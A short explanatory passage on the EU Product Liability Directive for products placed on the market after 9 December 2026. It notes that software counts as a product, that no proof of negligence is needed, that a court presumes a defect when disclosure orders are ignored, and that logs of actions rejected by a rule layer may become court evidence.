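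A new EU Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, will make it harder for manufacturers to shift blame to others. It treats software as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was negligent. If a manufacturer fails to comply with a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. A log of the actions that a rule layer rejected could then become evidence in court, even if the company did not want to publish it.
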